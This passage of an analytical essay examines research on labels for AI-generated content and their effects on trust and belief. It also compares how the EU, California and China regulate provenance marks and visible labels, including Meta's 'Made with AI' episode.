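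Distrust can also send people to sources they consider reliable. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers' trust in news fell by 0.1 SD, including their trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 per cent immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1 per cent higher, which corresponds to about a third fewer cancellations. The researchers argue that a trustworthy source becomes more valuable when people think misinformation is more common. However, these readers already had a newspaper to turn to, and people without one might disengage from the news.

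Labels on individual posts have not had such broad effects. In both of Altay and Gilardi's studies, trust in news did not fall significantly after people saw AI labels. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT had written an article did not increase general concern about online misinformation. *It Works When It Works* is a partial exception, but the scepticism it found was towards other images in the same experiment. On current evidence, public campaigns warning about AI fakes are more likely than labels to cause general distrust.

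### Repetition and differences between countries

Labels may also stop working as people get used to them. The brief compares this to "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring advertisements on web pages. Frequent labels could also make posting AI content seem normal by suggesting that it is everywhere.

No published experiment appears to have followed the same people through months of seeing AI labels. The studies of belief and sharing nearly all measured reactions within a single survey. Campante and colleagues tracked readers for five months, but after one warning rather than repeated labels. The "AI-generated" label had a larger effect on belief in Germany in 2025 than in the MIT team's first experiment in 2023, but the two studies used different images, questions and populations, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the effect fades over time.

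Wang and colleagues found one hint that familiarity weakens labels. Before reading the article, half of their participants read a short text about generative AI and its growing use in news. The researchers expected this text to strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but it weakened the effect. Perhaps people object less to AI once they know it is common, or the text may have made them suspicious of the article even without a label, so the label made less difference. Altay and Gilardi think that, over time, labels may lower belief more if people come to associate AI mostly with deception, and less if AI becomes an ordinary writing tool.

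The brief's main example of a difference between countries was that participants in China understood the word "artificial" differently from those elsewhere. Altay and Gilardi point out that in the same survey, Americans said they would feel negatively about people who share AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively. A label that puts off Americans might therefore have no effect on Brazilians, or even make a post more appealing to them. This remains a guess, because experiments on belief have mostly taken place in the United States, Britain and Germany.

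Wittenberg and colleagues warned that many different types of label would cause confusion, and platforms still word their labels differently, even within a single country. Meta replaced "Made with AI" with the vaguer "AI info", TikTok has used "Creator labeled as AI-generated", and YouTube's notice in the Washington Post test read "Altered or synthetic content", which doesn't mention AI.

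## Did the brief influence watermarking and disclosure policy?

Wittenberg and colleagues hoped governments would solve problems such as the differences between platforms' labels. Governments have since adopted several rules on marking and labelling AI content, and some resemble the brief's advice. But nothing on the public record links any law or regulation to the brief. Its clearest trace in an official document is a short passage in a report by an American standards agency.

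### What the brief asked governments to do

The most specific request concerned signed provenance records. Camera makers gain little by signing photographs if platforms discard the signatures, and platforms gain little by reading signatures if few files have them, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Wittenberg and colleagues thought governments were "well-positioned" to break this deadlock with mandates, which can require all the companies to act at once.

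The other two requests, both in a footnote, are that labels look alike wherever people see them and that the choice of regulator fit the scope of the rule.

The brief calls enforcement "an open question" and does not endorse a bill or propose legal text. This makes its influence hard to detect, because almost any law on provenance data would be consistent with it. Other groups were giving similar advice. The brief cites a framework for synthetic media that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had published earlier in 2023. A later rule that matches the brief may be due more to one of these groups, or to lobbying by companies that already used the C2PA standard.

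### Where policy documents cite it

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology surveyed ways of tracing and detecting AI content in November 2024. Its report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, warns that people sometimes assume synthetic content is harmful and other content is benign, and that labelling schemes built on this assumption will probably fail. It describes "one academic analysis" that separates process-based from impact-based labels and recommends matching a label's wording and tone to its purpose. The passage links to the MIT brief, and the bibliography lists the March 2024 version.

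This is a fair summary of the brief's main idea, and it shows that the idea reached people who advise the US government. But the summary takes up two sentences in a report of more than 70 pages, most of which are about technical methods. The report also imposes no duties. NIST found "limited consensus" about how to design labels, and left regulatory approaches largely outside its scope.

European drafting documents refer to research on labels, but they do not show that this brief in particular influenced them. In the second draft of a code of practice on AI labelling, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, the drafters say that "stakeholders and research" point to benefits from interactive labels. They do not name the research in that passage.

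The brief is also unlikely to have strongly influenced the European and Chinese rules, given when it came out. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act already required people to disclose deepfakes, and negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act less than two weeks after the brief's release. China had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023. The brief could have influenced California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature took up in 2024, but the Act uses different terms and does not distinguish labels that describe how content was made from warnings that it may be deceptive.

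### What became of the American measures of 2023

The executive order, the bill and the company pledges that formed the background to the brief did not produce a national labelling rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. NIST had already published its report, which uses the order's definition of "synthetic content". The AI Labeling Act of 2023 expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

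The pledges were voluntary and carried no penalties, but companies acted on them to some extent. Google developed an invisible watermark called SynthID, and OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in early 2024. However, Indicator found in its audits that platforms still failed to label much of this content two years later.

Five of the seven companies that made the pledges have since promised something similar in Europe, where the law backs it up. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the final code of practice. The other two, Amazon and Inflection, were not on the list on 18 November 2026. The code has one section on machine-readable marks and another on visible labels, and organisations can sign either or both. All five signed only the section on marks, partly because the section on labels is for organisations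 that publish AI content. This means the best-known signatories have not committed to the labels that the public would see.

### The rules in the EU, California and China

All three sets of rules rely on machine-readable marks, and none requires a harm label.

| Rules | Main dates | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older generators | Required for audio, images, video and text | Process label, required for deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
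| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | 2 August 2026 for generators; 2027 for platforms; 2028 for cameras | Required for audio, images and video | Process label, which the generator must offer but the user can decline |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Required in the file's metadata | Process label, required for content that might confuse the public |

The EU divides the duties between "providers", which supply AI systems, and "deployers", which use them for more than personal purposes. Providers must make sure that software can recognise their systems' output as AI-generated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market four extra months to comply, which ended on 2 December. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to combine several layers of marking, and fines can reach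 €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

Deployers must label deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This rule mixes the brief's two aims. The label tells viewers how the content was made, but the requirement depends partly on whether the content could fool someone. In terms of the brief's table, a fabricated video of a real event needs a visible label, while an obviously fantastical piece of AI art needs only the invisible mark. Spliced footage and miscaptioned photographs need neither if nobody used AI on them, however misleading they are.

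This is better targeted than a visible label on everything made with AI, and it avoids some of the side effects on harmless content that worried Wittenberg and colleagues. It still tries to fight deception by telling people how content was made, which is the mismatch they warned about. Because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, someone who posts a fake from a private account may have no duty to label it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce risks.

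A different rule covers text, requiring deployers to disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take an unexplained "AI-generated" label to mean that AI did all the work. The exemption brings the law closer to that interpretation, since a newspaper that drafts an article with AI and then edits it properly does not need to label it.

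The EU has also taken a step towards consistent formats. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an icon in three variants, but organisations can choose whether to use it. The brief suggested that the choice of regulator might depend on how much content a rule covers, but the EU divides the work mainly by who supplies the system. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, as well as AI systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most other cases.

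California's Act comes closest to the mandate the brief described. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users or visitors to embed a "latent" disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. Users can also add a visible process label, called a "manifest" disclosure.

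The amendment of October 2025 extended these duties to companies that handle the files later. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer generators that fail to add the required disclosures. From 2028, new cameras and phones must be able to record the origin of authentic photographs. Wittenberg and colleagues thought this kind of system for validating non-AI content might prevent an implied authenticity effect. If companies comply, California will have tackled the coordination problem at every point where signed records currently fail, except screenshots.

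China already requires platforms to check the metadata of uploaded files for a hidden mark and, if they find one, to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user says that AI made the content, the label must say that it may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, the label must call it suspected AI content. These graded labels are useful because detectors give probabilities, and NIST says that communicating this uncertainty to users is difficult. But many viewers probably won't notice the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

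A mandatory national standard accompanies the Chinese measures and sets out how labels should look, so China has gone further than the EU towards the uniformity the brief called for. A provider may still supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

### How "Made with AI" became an accusation

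Meta's experience in 2024 shows why a law that requires process labels may have unintended effects. In April, following advice from its Oversight Board, Meta announced that it would label images, video and audio "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard signals of AI use or when users disclosed it. Meta had surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82 per cent favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. The respondents wanted protection from deception, but Meta's label described how the content was made.

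Photographers soon complained that Meta's label was appearing on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game and suspected that a cropping tool had triggered it. Editing software can record the use of an AI feature in a file's metadata, and Meta's systems treated a small retouch the same as a fully AI-generated image. Even when the label was technically correct because the photographer had used a tool with AI in it, viewers took it to mean that the photograph was fake, which for a photojournalist is an accusation of misconduct.

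On 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu on content that people had only edited with AI, but kept it visible on AI-generated content.

The brief had advised neutral wording for process labels, and "Made with AI" is about as neutral as a short label can be. It is also close to "AI generated", which participants in the MIT survey associated with how content was made. Neutral wording was evidently not enough, because people wanted to know how much of the picture AI had made. The brief notes that AI content varies in its degree of "algorithmic intervention", but its table puts a family photo with strangers removed in the same column as a video made from scratch. A process label is supposed to explain how content was made, and one that ignores this difference will mislead people about that.

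Meta's solution also has a drawback, because the amount of AI in a picture is a poor guide to how deceptive it is. If someone uses AI to add a weapon to a real news photograph, the label may be moved to a menu because the photograph was only edited, while a harmless synthetic landscape keeps a visible label.

A better label would describe what AI did. When the BBC used AI to replace interviewees' faces and protect their identities, it told viewers through both narration and captions, according to a case study that NIST describes. The March draft of the EU code encouraged a second layer of labelling with details of what had been manipulated. The drafters left this optional because they recognised that not every deployer would have the technology.

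### Should governments require labels at all?

In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), Justyna Lisinska and Daniel Castro call mandatory labelling "neither a reasonable nor effective solution." They wrote the paper for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF. They say policymakers should build trust in the whole digital ecosystem instead of singling out AI. In their view, most AI output is harmless, and the harms that worry policymakers include disinformation, copying of other people's work, fraud and sexual exploitation.

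Labels would do little about several items on that list. A criminal who phones a parent using a clone of their child's voice will not disclose that the voice is fake. An image that infringes an artist's rights still does so when labelled. Disinformation often involves no AI. The brief makes this last point too, but Wittenberg and colleagues concluded from it that governments should decide what labels are for, whereas ITIF concludes that governments should not make labels compulsory.

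The best reply is that a mandate for machine-readable marks can be worthwhile even if it does not stop determined criminals. Many people who spread a fake did not make it and may not know it is fake. If the generator marks the file automatically and platforms preserve the mark, these people and their readers can find out where the file came from without relying on the creator's honesty. Companies have had several years to achieve this voluntarily, and even members of the same standards body still fail to recognise each other's content. An invisible mark also does little harm to honest users, because it lowers readers' trust in their work only if a platform displays it.

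Visible labels are harder to defend as a general requirement. The experiments found that they can lower belief in true content, and the German results suggest that labelling only a small share of AI images may make the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. A government that requires visible labels therefore needs either high coverage or a narrow rule that people understand. Displaying provenance data carries a similar risk. NIST cites research in which people trusted even honest media less when told that its provenance record was incomplete or false than when they saw no record. Platforms often damage these records, so requiring them to display the data but not to preserve it could hurt honest photographers.

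For these reasons, the case for compulsory marks seems stronger to me than the case for compulsory labels on everything made with AI. The EU and California have both moved in that direction. They require marks widely, but they require visible labels in fewer cases or leave them to the user. This approach does not answer ITIF's objection about harms that have nothing to do with false belief, and lawmakers have passed other laws to address some of those harms. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In the EU, the same regulation that extended the deadline for marks also banned AI systems intended to produce such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the day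 the extension for marks ended.
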